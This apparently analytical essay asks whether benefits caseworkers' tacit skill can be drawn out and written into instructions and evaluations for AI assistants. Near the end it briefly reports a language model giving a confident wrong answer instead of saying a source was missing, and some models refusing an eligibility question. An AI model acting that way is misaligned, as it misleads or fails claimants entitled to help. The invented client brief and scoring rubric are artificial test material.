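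Researchers have had more success studying what caseworkers do, although their findings partly conflict. Better Swedish caseworkers met their clients more often and used restrictive measures, such as compulsory work programmes, more. Better Austrian caseworkers referred people to more vacancies, while those who often cut off benefits or sent people on training courses did worse. In Denmark, however, *What Works for the Unemployed?* found that among people whose place on a course depended on their caseworker, classroom training raised employment by 29 per cent two years after they lost their jobs. The programmes differ, and Ziegler warns against treating his comparisons of methods as causal.

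So caseworkers can differ in ways that matter to clients but don't appear on a CV. Part of the difference may come from tacit knowledge, but it may just as easily come from effort or from how many vacancies a caseworker remembers to send. Claiming a benefit also depends less on employers and more on rules than finding a job does, so good practice among benefits navigators should be easier to copy.

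### What happens in an ordinary interview

Even good workers can help only if their job gives them the chance. Meyers, Glaser and Mac Donald (1998), in *On the front lines of welfare delivery*, observed welfare workers with clients after a US state changed its policy in the early 1990s. The state wanted workers to change the services and message they gave clients, but most conversations remained routine transactions, suited to processing claims and rationing scarce resources.

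*Conveying the Benefits of Employment* (Jewell and Glaser, 2003) describes similar fieldwork in four California counties. The state had begun to let people on welfare keep more of their earnings without losing eligibility, and wanted workers to tell them. Clients who hadn't heard about the change could not easily ask about it, so a good interviewer should have raised it. After five years of promotion, workers still hardly mentioned it. They typically had more than 200 cases each. The researchers often watched a worker do six or seven annual reviews in a row, none longer than five minutes. For most clients, this review was the only required meeting of the year.

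Five minutes is too short to show whether these workers had skill. In the same agencies, Jewell and Glaser saw appeals staff give expert advice that fitted the individual, and staff who ran job-search classes coach people personally. Those jobs left more room for conversation, and Lipsky would have predicted the difference. Still, when most workers have so little time, the attentive interviewer described in the ethnographies is a poor guide to what most clients get.

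Time pressure is only one problem. In a later trial of an AI assistant, caseworkers working without it scored only 49 per cent on a set of hard SNAP questions. Workers may also assess the same case differently. In *Implementing Welfare-to-Work Services*, Johnson, Chow and colleagues gave 52 welfare staff in northern California the same written case about an unmarried mother. Most agreed that her limited schooling, lack of health cover and signs of depression were problems, but the staff disagreed about her work history, skills and English, and about whether her income was adequate. Some thought her job and childcare helped her, while others saw them as obstacles.

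A real person in Cecilia's position would presumably have got a different plan depending on who saw her. But the study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers contacted 917 people and most of those who started on the case gave incomplete answers. A job can also be both a help and a hindrance, and staff who met Cecilia could have asked her about hers.

### Who gets the better service?

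If workers use their judgement differently for different people, some of what looks like insight may be prejudice. Johnson and colleagues cite two 2004 studies in which welfare staff were more likely to penalise clients of colour than white clients. They note that the cause could be bias, or other differences between the clients that made a penalty more likely.

A field experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the client's name. For *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), Hemker and Rink emailed German welfare offices as invented people who wanted help with benefits. The offices were about equally likely to answer whether the sender seemed German or foreign, so counting replies alone would have missed the difference in treatment. But people who seemed foreign got worse answers that explained less, which could put them off applying.

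Watkins-Hayes (2009), in *The New Welfare Bureaucrats*, used fieldwork in two very different communities in the northeastern United States to examine how such differences arise among staff who are trying to do the job properly. After the 1996 welfare reform, officers had to help clients find work as well as pay them, which involved them more closely in clients' lives and gave them more power. She argues that officers' race, class and idea of their profession then had more influence on how they worked. Two clients with the same problem may therefore get different help because one officer sees a side of it that the other misses. Such fieldwork can show how this happens, but not how much clients gain or lose by it.

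A shared background can help. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner found in *A Caseworker Like Me* that Swiss job seekers were about 4 percentage points more likely to find work if their caseworker matched them in gender, age, education and nationality. Matching on just one of these had no detectable effect. Caseworkers may understand clients like themselves more easily, as Collins's account of collective knowledge would suggest, or they may just try harder for them. Either way, an office with few foreign caseworkers will tend to serve foreign clients less well, even if nobody there dislikes them.

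### Indifference, enforcement and excessive care

The job can also distort a worker's judgement, even if it was good at the start. When the angry father shouted at him on his first day, Zacka felt three impulses: to drop everything and help the man, to put him in his place, and to carry on as if nothing had happened. He came to think that frontline workers tend to settle into one of these responses, which he calls caregiving, enforcement and indifference.

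An indifferent worker processes the cleaner's form correctly but does not look up when she mentions her back. An enforcer hears that her nephew lives with her and starts looking for hidden wages. A caregiver gives her an hour while six other people wait, and may not question a figure that looks wrong. Each is doing part of the job, but Zacka objects that they have stopped seeing the rest, which includes being fair, efficient and respectful.

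He attributes the drift to the gap between what the public asks of these workers and the resources it gives them. Nobody can be patient with every client, strict about every rule and still finish on time. Workers get some relief by deciding that only one of these is really their job. They may remain honest, hard-working and technically excellent, so a manager who checks their files might not notice the drift.

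The distortion affects the skills in question because it comes before any decision. A worker cannot weigh a problem she has not noticed, and what she notices depends on what she thinks her job is. More training in the rules would not help much. The caseworkers at Lakeside had learned suspicion as a professional skill, and it probably did catch some false claims, but it would also have made them worse at hearing why someone really had no papers. Zacka doubts that any character trait is purely helpful in this work. Workers need to move between sympathy, strictness and distance, and they depend on their colleagues and their own daily habits to keep that ability. He developed this account from a single agency and other people's fieldwork, so it explains how good workers can go wrong but not how many do.

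### When can a client trust a worker's intuition?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how expert intuition fails, and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others who used it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that trusting an expert's intuition requires that the work contain regular patterns and that the expert have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. They did not consider the expert's own confidence a reliable sign that the intuition was right. They also thought that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job and not at others, which seems true of benefits work.

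| Skill | Are there regular patterns? | Does the worker find out about mistakes? | Evidence that workers do it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting someone through an application | Yes | Usually within weeks | Randomised trials in the United States and France |
| Knowing what proof an office accepts | Yes, until the rules or staff change | Usually within weeks | Observation, plus trials that combine it with other help |
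| Gaining a client's trust | To some extent | At once if she gets annoyed, rarely if she just holds something back | Vargas's 25 recorded encounters |
| Finding unstated needs | Yes, since many problems come in groups | Rarely | Observed interviews, in which advisers found some needs and missed many |
| Recognising a misframed request | Often, where rules fix what each remedy can do | Sometimes, if the client comes back | Mostly advisers' own accounts |
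| Judging who is lying or deserves an exception | Unclear | Very rarely | Workers' own accounts, and some evidence of bias |

A navigator who sends in a photograph of a pay slip soon learns whether the office will accept it. After a few dozen cases she should have a good idea of what works, though a change like the one in July 2025 can suddenly make some of what she knows wrong. The eligibility worker who rejects the photograph learns much less, because if the pay slip was genuine and the client gives up, the worker doesn't find out that she made a mistake.

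Feedback on unstated needs is similarly lopsided. An adviser knows about every need she uncovers but hears about almost none of those she misses, because the client thanks her and goes home. Moorhead and Robinson found the missed problems only by telephoning clients afterwards, and without those calls the advisers would probably never have known. After twenty years, an adviser could remember hundreds of successes and sincerely believe that she seldom overlooks anything.

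When a request is misframed, the worker sees at most what happened after the advice she gave. If she tells the cleaner to hand in her pay slips and the benefit starts, the advice looks right, even if an appeal would also have recovered the money for March. Employment caseworkers have the same difficulty when they choose a programme for someone. Lechner and Smith's *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* found that Swiss caseworkers did not do a very good job of matching unemployed people to programmes in 1998. This is unsurprising, because even economists with national records still disagree about whether training courses help. A caseworker has a few hundred clients and never sees how any of them would have done on a different programme.

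Kahneman and Klein's conditions may also explain why Swedish caseworkers stopped improving after about two years. By then they may have learned whatever the job gives clear feedback on. The cause could also be something else, such as boredom or good staff leaving for better jobs. Still, the finding is a reason for employers to be cautious about treating long service as proof of skill, particularly when choosing whose judgement to copy.

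The case for practical help with applications is therefore strong, and workers' knowledge of documents and local procedure is probably part of why it works. Workers do find unstated needs, but it isn't safe to assume that they do so reliably. The evidence that they can recognise misframed requests comes largely from the workers themselves, although the SNAP rules show how much this skill could be worth to a client. The case for trusting their sense of who is lying or who deserves help is the weakest.

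An advice agency could supply some of the missing feedback by phoning a few clients each month and reading them a list of common problems, as Moorhead and Robinson did. It could also send in actors with prepared histories. The agency would know every need in those histories, so it could tell the advisers exactly what they had missed.

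## Can this knowledge be drawn out of the people who have it?

Even if an advice agency phones enough clients to learn which of its advisers miss the fewest problems, it still has to find out what those advisers do differently. Researchers call this elicitation and do it by interviewing skilled people, watching them work or analysing recordings of them. The cheapest way is to ask an expert to explain the job, but experts leave out a great deal without realising it.

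### What experts leave out

Some of the clearest measurements come from surgery, because researchers can draw up a fairly complete list of the steps in a procedure. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a master list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the three surgeons left out 51 per cent of the physical actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In later interviews about the same procedure, they mentioned 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent after structured questions.

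Three surgeons and one procedure are too few to give a general figure. Nobody seems to have measured the same thing for benefits workers, and doing so would be harder because no master list exists for a conversation. But the pattern is plausible for them too. With practice, people stop having to think about a step, and a trainee can't see decisions by watching. If you ask a navigator how she helps with a SNAP application, she will probably describe the form, the documents and the interview, but she may well leave out what made her ask who cooks.

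People also give reasons that are not the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the stockings and nobody mentioned the position. A worker who explains why she doubted a client's story may be doing the same thing, and neither she nor the interviewer would know.

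Memory is also a problem when the skill is in the wording. Toerien, Sainsbury and colleagues (2013), in *Putting Personalisation into Practice*, point out that nobody can be expected to remember the exact words of a past conversation. An adviser will remember that she asked about other concerns, but not whether she said "anything else" or "something else".

### Going back through one hard case

The critical decision interview reduces the first of these problems. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, who tended to say that they didn't make decisions. The interviewer asks about one incident, rather than how someone does the job, and goes over it several times, which can take up to two hours. The example here is invented.

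**Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks a navigator for a case she handled herself and remembers well, in which her judgement changed what happened. Routine cases are no use because she could have handled them by following the manual. She chooses the case of a 63-year-old man who came in to ask when the food pantry was open and left with an application to get his SNAP benefits back.

The navigator tells the story once without interruption. The interviewer then tells it back to her, and together they build a timeline. In her story, the man asked about the pantry. She asked if he got SNAP, and he said, "We used to." When he opened his bag to find a pen, she saw a bundle of unopened letters and asked who usually dealt with the post. He said his wife had, until she died in the spring. The navigator called the benefits office and learned that his SNAP had stopped because nobody had renewed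 it. The interviewer marks two points where the navigator could have acted differently, after the man said "We used to" and when she saw the letters.

**Probing cues and alternatives.** At each of those points, the interviewer asks what she saw or heard, what she thought was going on and what else she considered doing. She says people usually know why a benefit stopped and are often angry about it, but he was vague. When she saw the letters, she thought he might be in debt or might not read well. She asked about the post because he could answer that without embarrassment in either case. She would probably not have mentioned this reason in a general account of her work.

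The interviewer can ask the navigator what a novice would miss. She says that a new volunteer would have told the man the pantry's hours. A better volunteer would have asked if he had received a renewal notice, and he would have truthfully said that he didn't know of one. The interviewer can also change the facts of the case. If the letters had been open, the navigator says, she would have asked to see the most recent one and not asked about the post.

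The agency can now give trainees a case with two cues, two rejected explanations and a question that worked, but not a general rule that unopened letters mean bereavement.

The best evidence that this kind of interview finds something new comes from nursing. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 17 experienced nurses who looked after premature babies and often sensed that a baby was developing an infection. At first the nurses gave only vague descriptions of what they noticed. The researchers then took them back through particular cases and compiled a list of 70 signs, 25 of which did not appear in the medical or training literature. The signs later went into training material for new nurses.

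The nurses had an advantage over benefits navigators, though, because a laboratory test would soon show whether the baby was infected. Navigators rarely find out what they missed, so a critical decision interview will mostly collect cases in which they noticed something. Even if the interviewer asks for a case that went wrong, a navigator can only offer one she knows about. She may also have worked out her reason for asking about the post only afterwards. Comparing her account with the case file would check the order of events but not what she was thinking at the time.

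### What the Jobcentre recordings showed

The most convincing success in benefits work relied on recorded interviews rather than anyone's memory. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid a University of York team to find out what its personal advisers did in interviews and what worked. Jobcentre Plus, which ran working-age benefits, held almost 950,000 of these interviews a month in 2009, but nobody had filmed them for research before this study. Between July 2007 and June 2008, the team made 243 recordings with 47 advisers at eight Jobcentre Plus offices and two private providers. The main report drew on a smaller set, which DWP puts at 188 filmed interviews.

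The researchers used conversation analysis, a method from sociology that treats the details of talk as evidence. They transcribed pauses, overlaps and changes of intonation, then collected every instance of a given activity, such as asking about job plans. They sorted the instances by how the adviser carried out the activity and looked at what the claimant did next.

The clearest result concerns lone parents, who had to attend interviews but did not have to look for work until their children were older. Advisers typically asked if they were looking for work "at the moment". The parents said no, which was true and allowed, and the discussion of work ended there. Sometimes an adviser asked instead about looking for work "in the future", and parents began to talk about what they might do to prepare. The University of York's *Advising the advisers* describes both effects as routine and reports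 the same pattern whatever the age of the child.

Standard training would not have produced this finding. Trainers tell advisers to ask open questions, but both of these are closed, as the University of York's *It's not what you say it's the way that you say it* (2015) notes. Advisers are also unlikely to have volunteered it in an interview, because those who used either wording would presumably have said only that they asked parents about work.

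Other comparisons are more about finding out what a client needs. Toerien and colleagues describe two young graduates, in different parts of the country, who both wanted to work in photography or design and were claiming unemployment benefit for the first time. There were few such jobs near either of them, and their advisers worked under the same rules. One adviser quickly said that the claimant needed a more realistic goal as a backup, and the young man reluctantly agreed to retail. Only later did he mention that he had a job interview coming up and was willing to move, which made his original goal look much more realistic. The other adviser asked what kind of photography the claimant did and whether he had thought about self-employment, then gave him 13 weeks in which he had to look only for photography work.

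The recordings could also show where an official procedure was failing. Advisers often calculated for lone parents how much better off they would be in work. *A study of language and communication between advisers and claimants*, by Drew, Toerien and colleagues, found that parents at a first interview usually responded with indifference or worse, while those at later interviews were more positive. The calculation seems to have helped people who were already nearly ready to work. Parents signed up for a voluntary support programme during the interview only when the adviser explicitly invited them, not when the adviser just told them about it, although there were too few cases for a statistical test.

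These are comparisons of ordinary practice, so an adviser may have asked about the future because the parent already seemed interested. The advisers were volunteers, so the sample probably left out the worst interviewers. The bigger limitation is that Drew and colleagues didn't follow claimants to see whether they found jobs. They judged a technique effective if, for example, the claimant showed that she understood, became more positive about work or committed herself to a step during the interview.

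An agency that copies a technique from recordings also copies somebody's view of what the conversation is for. DWP wanted to move people towards work, and its summary of the findings lists as a problem that claimants sometimes "deflected" the conversation to their medical conditions. A navigator might learn more from that deflection than from the rest of the interview. If an adviser asked the cleaner about longer hours and she began to talk about her back, the York measure could count it as a setback, even though her back problem might exempt her from SNAP's work rule.

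### From recordings to training

By the time DWP published the main report in June 2010, Jobcentre Plus had already given advisers and managers new materials that drew on it. A civil servant told the university that the findings had also influenced decisions about a tool for sorting claimants into groups, because the tool was getting in the way of the interviews.

The University of York's *Jobcentre Plus Advisory Workshop* (2013) describes a two-day workshop that researchers ran for 15 advisers in York in June 2013, as a space for experienced staff to reflect on their own practice. The researchers showed clips of real interviews and asked the advisers to discuss in groups how they would handle the same difficulties. This is a sensible way to pass on knowledge that people can show more easily than describe. One adviser wrote afterwards that the workshop "brought home how much we need to simplify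 communications".

The workshop was a pilot for a randomised trial in which DWP planned to compare ways of training advisers. The trial could have shown whether advisers who learn these techniques get better results than those who don't, which is the most important remaining question. DWP does not appear to have published a result. When the university described the project again in January 2015, it mentioned the workshop but not the trial. The trial may never have taken place, or DWP may have run it and not released the findings.

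Even a good result might have been hard to put into practice. Toerien and colleagues note that advisers had a list of tasks to get through in each interview, and that managers observed them with a checklist that recorded whether they had done certain things, but not how. An adviser could ask about work "at the moment", hear "no" and get the tick. Toerien and colleagues thought that in the more personal moments in the recordings, advisers were trying to work around this system.

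### An adviser built from the rules of conversation

Researchers had tried to put an adviser's knowledge into software two decades earlier, when the British government already had some experience with simpler programs. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, reports that the Department of Health and Social Security was developing a microcomputer program to let the public check which benefits they might get. The program was based on a University of Surrey design, and the department expected development and trials to cost about £80,000.

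The next project, a five-year "demonstrator" for the same department, was much more ambitious. It was backed by the Alvey programme, which funded British research on advanced computing. In Hansard (1985) a minister called it a system for benefit assessment. The partners were the computer companies ICL and Logica, Imperial College London, and the universities of Lancaster, Liverpool and Surrey. The partners meant the demonstrator to show what was possible and did not expect the department to use the results directly.

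One part of the project put the law into logical form to help officials who designed benefits. *Support for Policy Makers* (Bench-Capon, 1987) describes a prototype with about 130 rules, covering all the main benefits in outline, which Bench-Capon did not intend to replace anybody. The program inferred that someone who had reached pension age was at least 60, and raised this to 65 when told that the person was a man. Most of the rules came from legislation, so the researchers did not need to draw them out of a skilled worker. But one rule depended on whether a woman was living with a partner, which the program took as true or false. If a client's boyfriend "stays sometimes", most of the adviser's work would be deciding whether that counts as living together.

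Frohlich and Luff, researchers at Surrey, worked on how their Advice System conversed with clients, who were meant to use it by themselves. They drew on conversation analysis, the method the York team later used on Jobcentre interviews. Gilbert, a colleague on the project, explains that people don't usually plan a whole conversation. They manage it a turn at a time, and treat the end of each clause as a point where someone else may start speaking. Most programs of the time displayed a question, waited for an answer and could not be interrupted.

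*Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?* (Hirst, 1991), a review essay, gives the fullest critical account of the result. Users of the Advice System built sentences by choosing phrases from menus with a mouse. Each contribution was a question, an answer or a statement, and came from either the user or the system, which made six kinds. The rules excluded ten or eleven of the 36 possible pairs of one kind following another.

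The user ended each phrase with either a full stop to finish her turn or three dots to keep it. After three dots, the system could interrupt only to ask for clarification. While giving advice, the system paused after each phrase and briefly showed a button marked "LET ME SPEAK".

It also had rules for repair, the conversation analysts' term for how people fix misunderstandings. If the system could not interpret the user's input, it displayed "What?" so that she could correct herself, because people generally prefer to correct their own mistakes. Every so often it displayed "OK?", and if she answered no, it tried to fix the problem. A conversation could end only after each side had passed up at least one chance to continue, though a user in a hurry could press "I HAVE TO GO". The rule about endings might have been useful in benefits advice, because several of the telephone clients Burton observed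 raised something important only as the call was ending.

Hirst thought there were good ideas here but criticised several of them. A question usually does end a speaker's turn, but Frohlich and Luff's rules required it to, so a user could not add a statement after one. Hirst's counterexample was "Can I get disability benefits? I broke my arm at work last week." People talk like this all the time, and the second sentence contains the fact an adviser most needs, since an injury at work may qualify her for different benefits from an injury at home. The user could presumably have mentioned the broken arm first, but she would have had to know that it mattered.

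He also doubted that "What?" would help. Earlier research had found that people respond to it by repeating the sentence or simplifying its grammar, but a benefits program was more likely to have trouble with the meaning. In another experiment in the same book, Pirkko Raudaskoski tested a simulated telephone message service that could ask callers in several ways to clarify what they wanted. One caller tried to leave a message for someone called Eve. The system did not understand and asked what she wanted to do, which she took as an invitation to dictate the message. After several more rounds, she moved on to her next message, believing that she had left the first. A client could easily leave an automated benefits service wrongly believing that she had reported a change in her hours.

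Frohlich and Luff described the Advice System before they had tried it on real users, though they planned to. Hirst warned that programs designed to be helpful had often confused people more than plain ones did. He added that this one had so many new features that it would be hard to tell from a test which ones worked. He also found the description too vague to judge how much the system understood, and wondered if it was only "Eliza with a mouse", a reference to the 1960s program that imitated a therapist by repeating people's words back to them.

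### Are there rules to copy?

Graham Button, writing in the same book, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He accepted the regularities that conversation analysts had found, but argued that the rules only describe patterns that emerge from conversation and, in Cooper's summary in *Book reviews*, "play no causal role". On his view, a program that follows the rules would produce something like a conversation, but not in the way people do.

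Hirst gives an example that helps explain Button's argument. Someone who asks, "Can you tell me how to get to your place by bus?" may want directions or may be hoping for a lift. If the other person offers to pick her up, the question becomes a request for a lift. A rule such as "after a question, give an answer" doesn't explain this, because the reply changed what the question was. Similarly, if a client says, "My boyfriend stays sometimes," and the worker asks whether they buy food together, the remark becomes a statement about the household. If the worker instead asks whether the landlord has complained, it becomes a worry about the lease, and the client may go along with either interpretation.

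He also argued that rules don't settle when to apply them. People can never finish listing the situations in which a rule holds, so someone has to judge each time whether it applies. Courts, for example, still have to decide what an act covers, however carefully Parliament words it. Suchman (1985) reached a similar conclusion about instructions in *Plans and Situated Actions*. Their meaning depends on circumstances that nobody can fully set out beforehand, and she considered this an intractable problem for designers who try.

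Among the other contributors, Norman and Thomas agreed with Button but thought it didn't matter, because designers can learn what people expect from a conversation without reproducing its causes. Frohlich and Luff insisted that they had built findings from conversation analysis into their program, and said that whether this worked was for others to test. Gilbert and two colleagues showed that a program could hold several interpretations of a remark at once and choose between them later. Hirst was not persuaded, because labelling the parts of a finished conversation is much easier than taking part in one.

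Hirst's own reply is the strongest. A program can store its rules as information and reason about which to use for a given purpose, instead of obeying them blindly. This is close to what Button said people do. To decide whether a rule fits a new situation, the program can compare the situation with earlier cases, as judges do. Hirst thought that, for practical purposes, a program's conversations need only be similar enough to human ones to be useful. That seems right for benefits advice, where identifying the correct benefit for a client matters more than modeling human talk faithfully.

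Much of this dispute is less urgent now that language models learn from examples instead of written rules of conversation. None of them would have trouble understanding a broken arm mentioned after a question. But Button's second point still applies to anyone who turns a finding from recordings into an instruction. "Ask about work in the future" is good advice for an interview with a lone parent who has time to plan, but it would be absurd with a client who has come in because her landlord is changing the locks that afternoon. Nobody could compile a full list of such exceptions from the York recordings.

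Meanwhile, software did take over the part of the job that was already written down. An editorial in the CTI Centre for Human Services' *New Technology in the Human Services* (1991) called benefit calculators one of the most conspicuous successes of computing in social services. The rules were complicated and changed often, and most social workers used them too rarely to keep up. According to Morgan, in *Social welfare benefits and technology*, the government redesigned means-tested benefits in April 1988 partly to make the rules easier to compute. The old scheme had depended more on human assessment and left some room for discretion, so the redesign partly removed the need for judgement instead of capturing it.

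Machines that clients could consult by themselves developed slowly. Hansard (1994) records at least 1,100 terminals in offices and advice centres that gave general information about benefits, but none that calculated what a person was due. The Benefits Agency was still trying to find out whether people would put up with entering all the data needed for a calculation. Treloar (2005) told fellow advisers in *electronic advice* that the body in charge of legal aid was then inviting bids to build an expert system in debt and benefits law.

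### What interviews and recordings can reach

How much of a worker's knowledge can be drawn out depends on why the worker hasn't put it into words. The reasons in the table are based on Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, but the suggested methods are not his, and nobody has tested them against each other in benefits work.

| Why the knowledge is unsaid | What might draw it out | What would probably still be missing |
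|---|---|---|
| Workers conceal it | Confidential interviews by someone outside the agency | Anything that could cost them a job or a favour |
| They can only show it | A collection of real examples, such as accepted and rejected documents | Cases unlike any in the collection |
| Writing it all down would take too long | A shared directory that workers correct as they use it | Whatever changed this week |
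| They misjudge what others know | A real trainee who asks the questions | Anything the trainee also takes for granted |
| They don't know that they know it | Recordings of many workers doing the same task | Why the worker did it |
| It depends on the eye or ear | Audio or video, with a record of how each case turned out | Anything the microphone or camera missed |
| It comes from living among the clients | Long fieldwork, and conversations with clients as well as staff | Probably a lot |

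A recording captures a worker's exact words, which an interview can't, but it leaves out her reasons. An agency can get both by playing her the recording, stopping it where she changed direction, and asking why. It could also show the same clip to two workers together, to bring out the kind of disagreement that Zacka found useful.

Recordings are expensive, though. The York study cost £366,015, and conversation analysts need many examples of the same activity to compare. Jobcentre advisers ask lone parents about work every day, but they may see a widower with a bag of unopened letters only once a year, so a critical decision interview would be a better way to learn from his case. Transcription software now removes some of the cost, but somebody still has to get the clients' consent. About 80 per cent of the claimants whom the York team approached agreed. Those who refused probably included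 people with something to hide from the benefits office, who are often the clients with whom an adviser needs the most skill.

The hardest knowledge to collect is what workers learn by living among their clients. A navigator could explain what "stays sometimes" usually means in her neighbourhood, and that would be worth writing down. But her explanation would be based on the people she has met so far, and she will revise it as she meets more.

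### Why workers might not want to tell

Many workers have good reasons not to share what they know, though everything so far assumes they want to. The Minnesota navigator who told people to leave an employer's insurance off the form could describe the trick in one sentence. But if a researcher wrote it down, the state might close the loophole, discipline the navigator or reopen the applications. Both the people who got insurance that way and the next people to need it would be worse off.

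These secrets call for different responses. Jim, who entered long-separated clients as unmarried, had checked his reading of the law with federal officials. His solution could go in a manual now, where it would help more people. An agency should not build the Minnesota trick into an assistant, given the risk to clients. The honest response is to report that the website is rejecting people who qualify and get it fixed. But an agency that asks workers for their workarounds should expect them to wonder which response they will get.

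Navigators also rely on favours, which are hard to share more widely. A supervisor who quietly reverses wrong denials would soon stop if an AI assistant gave out her number. It is still worth recording how a navigator recognises a wrong denial and what she sends to prove it, because other people could use that knowledge through the ordinary channels.

Workers may also hold back to protect themselves. Some will suspect, perhaps rightly, that the agency wants their knowledge so that it can employ fewer of them. Others would be embarrassed to reveal things such as the private categories staff use to sort clients. Paying workers for their time and letting them approve what goes into the final version would help with the first worry, at least if the employer also gives a believable answer about whether jobs will be cut. Confidential interviews would help with the second. An employer who both runs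 the interviews and appraises the staff can't easily offer either remedy.

Clients also have an interest in who gets this knowledge. *Advising the advisers*, from the University of York, quotes a civil servant who had worked with the Jobcentre researchers and later moved to a benefit fraud team. Four years on, the official was using what the project had taught about "asking the right questions" to prepare staff for fraud interviews. Investigating fraud is legitimate, but a navigator whose clients talk to her because she is not the benefits office might reasonably ask, before she agrees to a recording, who else will learn how she gets them to talk.

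## Can it be written as instructions and marking criteria for an assistant?

An agency that has recorded its best navigators still has to turn what it learned into instructions a model can follow and criteria an examiner can mark against. Regulators faced part of this problem when they wrote rules for human interviewers. The federal rule on SNAP interviews (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) requires interviewers to do more than review the application. They "must explore and resolve with the household unclear and incomplete information". This describes much of the skill but doesn't explain how to exercise it. The rule is very specific about things an inspector can check. For example, an applicant who can't write her name may sign with an X, and a state may not call her in for an interview solely to take her photograph.

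The rule also applies only to information that looks unclear or incomplete, and the cleaner's form looks fine. She left the line for medical costs blank, as a healthy person would, so a worker could follow the rule exactly and never learn about her medicines.

Official guidance comes somewhat closer to explaining how to do the work. USDA's *Exploring*, a page of interview advice, tells workers to establish early who belongs to the household by discussing family relationships and who buys and prepares food separately. It also tells them to paraphrase what the client said in fewer words and without adding details. A sheet of telephone hints from Massachusetts, hosted by Nourish California (2009), is more specific. It advises workers to ask "How much is your rent?" instead of "Has your rent changed?" A new worker could follow that advice the same day, and a supervisor could check a recording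 to see whether she had. But the sheet also tells workers to keep the applicant focused, and a worker who does this too strictly will cut off tangents, where one of Moorhead and Robinson's solicitors found that other problems come up.

### Rules that can become code

Eligibility rules are much easier to write down. Under an approach called Rules as Code, a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can run. From June 2024 to February 2025, two groups at Georgetown University tested whether language models could help with this. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes the results, mostly for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

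In one experiment, the researchers wrote a template of SNAP rules with blanks for the values, such as the income limit for each household size, and asked the model to fill it in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without passages from the states' manuals, it got none of the income or asset limits right. When software supplied those passages, it filled in almost everything correctly. One of the few errors was about how long Georgia certifies households. The relevant passage was missing from the collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of reporting that it was missing.

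Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o an excerpt from Georgia's manual and asked for code to decide who must register for work. With a short prompt, it wrote a program that crashed on some 16- and 17-year-olds because the code used their school status without having collected it from the user. Detailed instructions produced the best version. Splitting the job into a summary, an outline and then code produced worse results because details disappeared at each step. For example, the outline exempted every carer, but the manual exempts only those looking after a child under six or someone incapacitated.

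These failures are weak evidence about current models. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) already found that o3, a later OpenAI model, showed promise at turning statutes into logic. British researchers coded an outline of the main benefits by hand in the 1980s, so it would not be surprising if machines can now do most of this work.

Even a perfect program would need somebody to give it the facts. If the worker enters zero for the cleaner's medicines, her benefit will be too low even though the arithmetic is correct. The Georgia program at least stopped when it lacked a fact, whereas an assistant can give a fluent answer without it.

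The Georgetown researchers also wrote rubrics, which show how easily marking criteria can penalize a navigator's skill. For the chatbot experiment, two people scored answers from 1 to 5 for how current and state-specific, how complete and how relevant they were. A relevant answer had to stay on the question and add no unnecessary details. Suppose the cleaner asks whether people with jobs can get SNAP, and the assistant says yes and then asks what she spends on medicines. A strict marker could take off points for the question about medicines, even though it is the best part of the reply.

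### One question about savings

Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a better attempt to write down what an expert knows. Propel makes an app for people on SNAP. Its employee Dave Guarino, who knows the programme well, began by asking many models questions and taking notes on their answers. He kept returning to the question "What is the SNAP asset limit?"

From October 2026, the federal asset limit for SNAP is $3,000, or $4,750 for a household with someone who is disabled or aged 60 or over, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memo to the states. But most applicants face no asset limit, because states can waive it through a policy called broad-based categorical eligibility. Under this policy, a household qualifies for SNAP partly because it qualifies for another benefit, often just a brochure.

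The chart in USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) lists 43 states that use the policy, only five of which set an asset limit. Including the seven states missing from the chart, 12 keep some limit. Texas allows $5,000 and Nebraska $25,000 in liquid assets. Arkansas allows $5,500, but only for 12 months in every five years. New York uses the policy only for households with earnings or dependent-care costs, so two neighbours with the same savings can get different answers.

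Guarino therefore fails an answer that gives only the federal figure, although it is accurate. That judgement can become an instruction for an assistant:

> If someone asks about the asset limit, give the federal figure and explain that most states don't apply it. Ask which state they live in and whether they are asking about their own savings. Look up that state's current rule before saying whether the savings affect eligibility. Don't suggest that they give money away to qualify.

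The last sentence is there because federal rules can disqualify someone for up to a year if they knowingly transfer assets to get SNAP.

To check whether an answer followed the instruction, Propel first considered looking for a word such as "eliminated". This is easy to automate, but a model could pass by wrongly writing that Texas has eliminated its limit. Asking another model to judge the substance of the answer is more flexible. Propel also wrote a pair of questions about whether someone with no income and $10,000 in the bank is eligible. The right answer is no in Texas and yes in California. In early 2025, OpenAI's models all got the California question wrong or refused to answer it, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the Texas question and an older, smaller Gemini model passed.

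These pairs test whether a model knows the rule, but each question already includes the state and the savings. A real client may mention neither. Testing the navigator's skill therefore requires a simulated client who doesn't volunteer these facts, played by an actor or a model from a written brief. The following brief is invented.

The client is the 61-year-old cleaner. She lives in Ohio, which has no asset limit, and has $6,000 saved for her funeral. She opens with "What's the asset limit for food stamps?" She names her state if asked where she lives, and mentions the money if asked about savings or why she wants to know. If asked whether there is anything else, she says no. If the assistant gives only a figure below $6,000, she says, "Oh, I've got too much, then," and ends the conversation. A second brief is identical except that she lives in Texas, where $6,000 is over the limit.

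| What the examiner looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds out which state she lives in | 2 |
| Finds out that she has $6,000 saved | 2 |
| Correctly tells her whether the $6,000 rules her out | 4 |
| Gives her a next step she can take | 1 |
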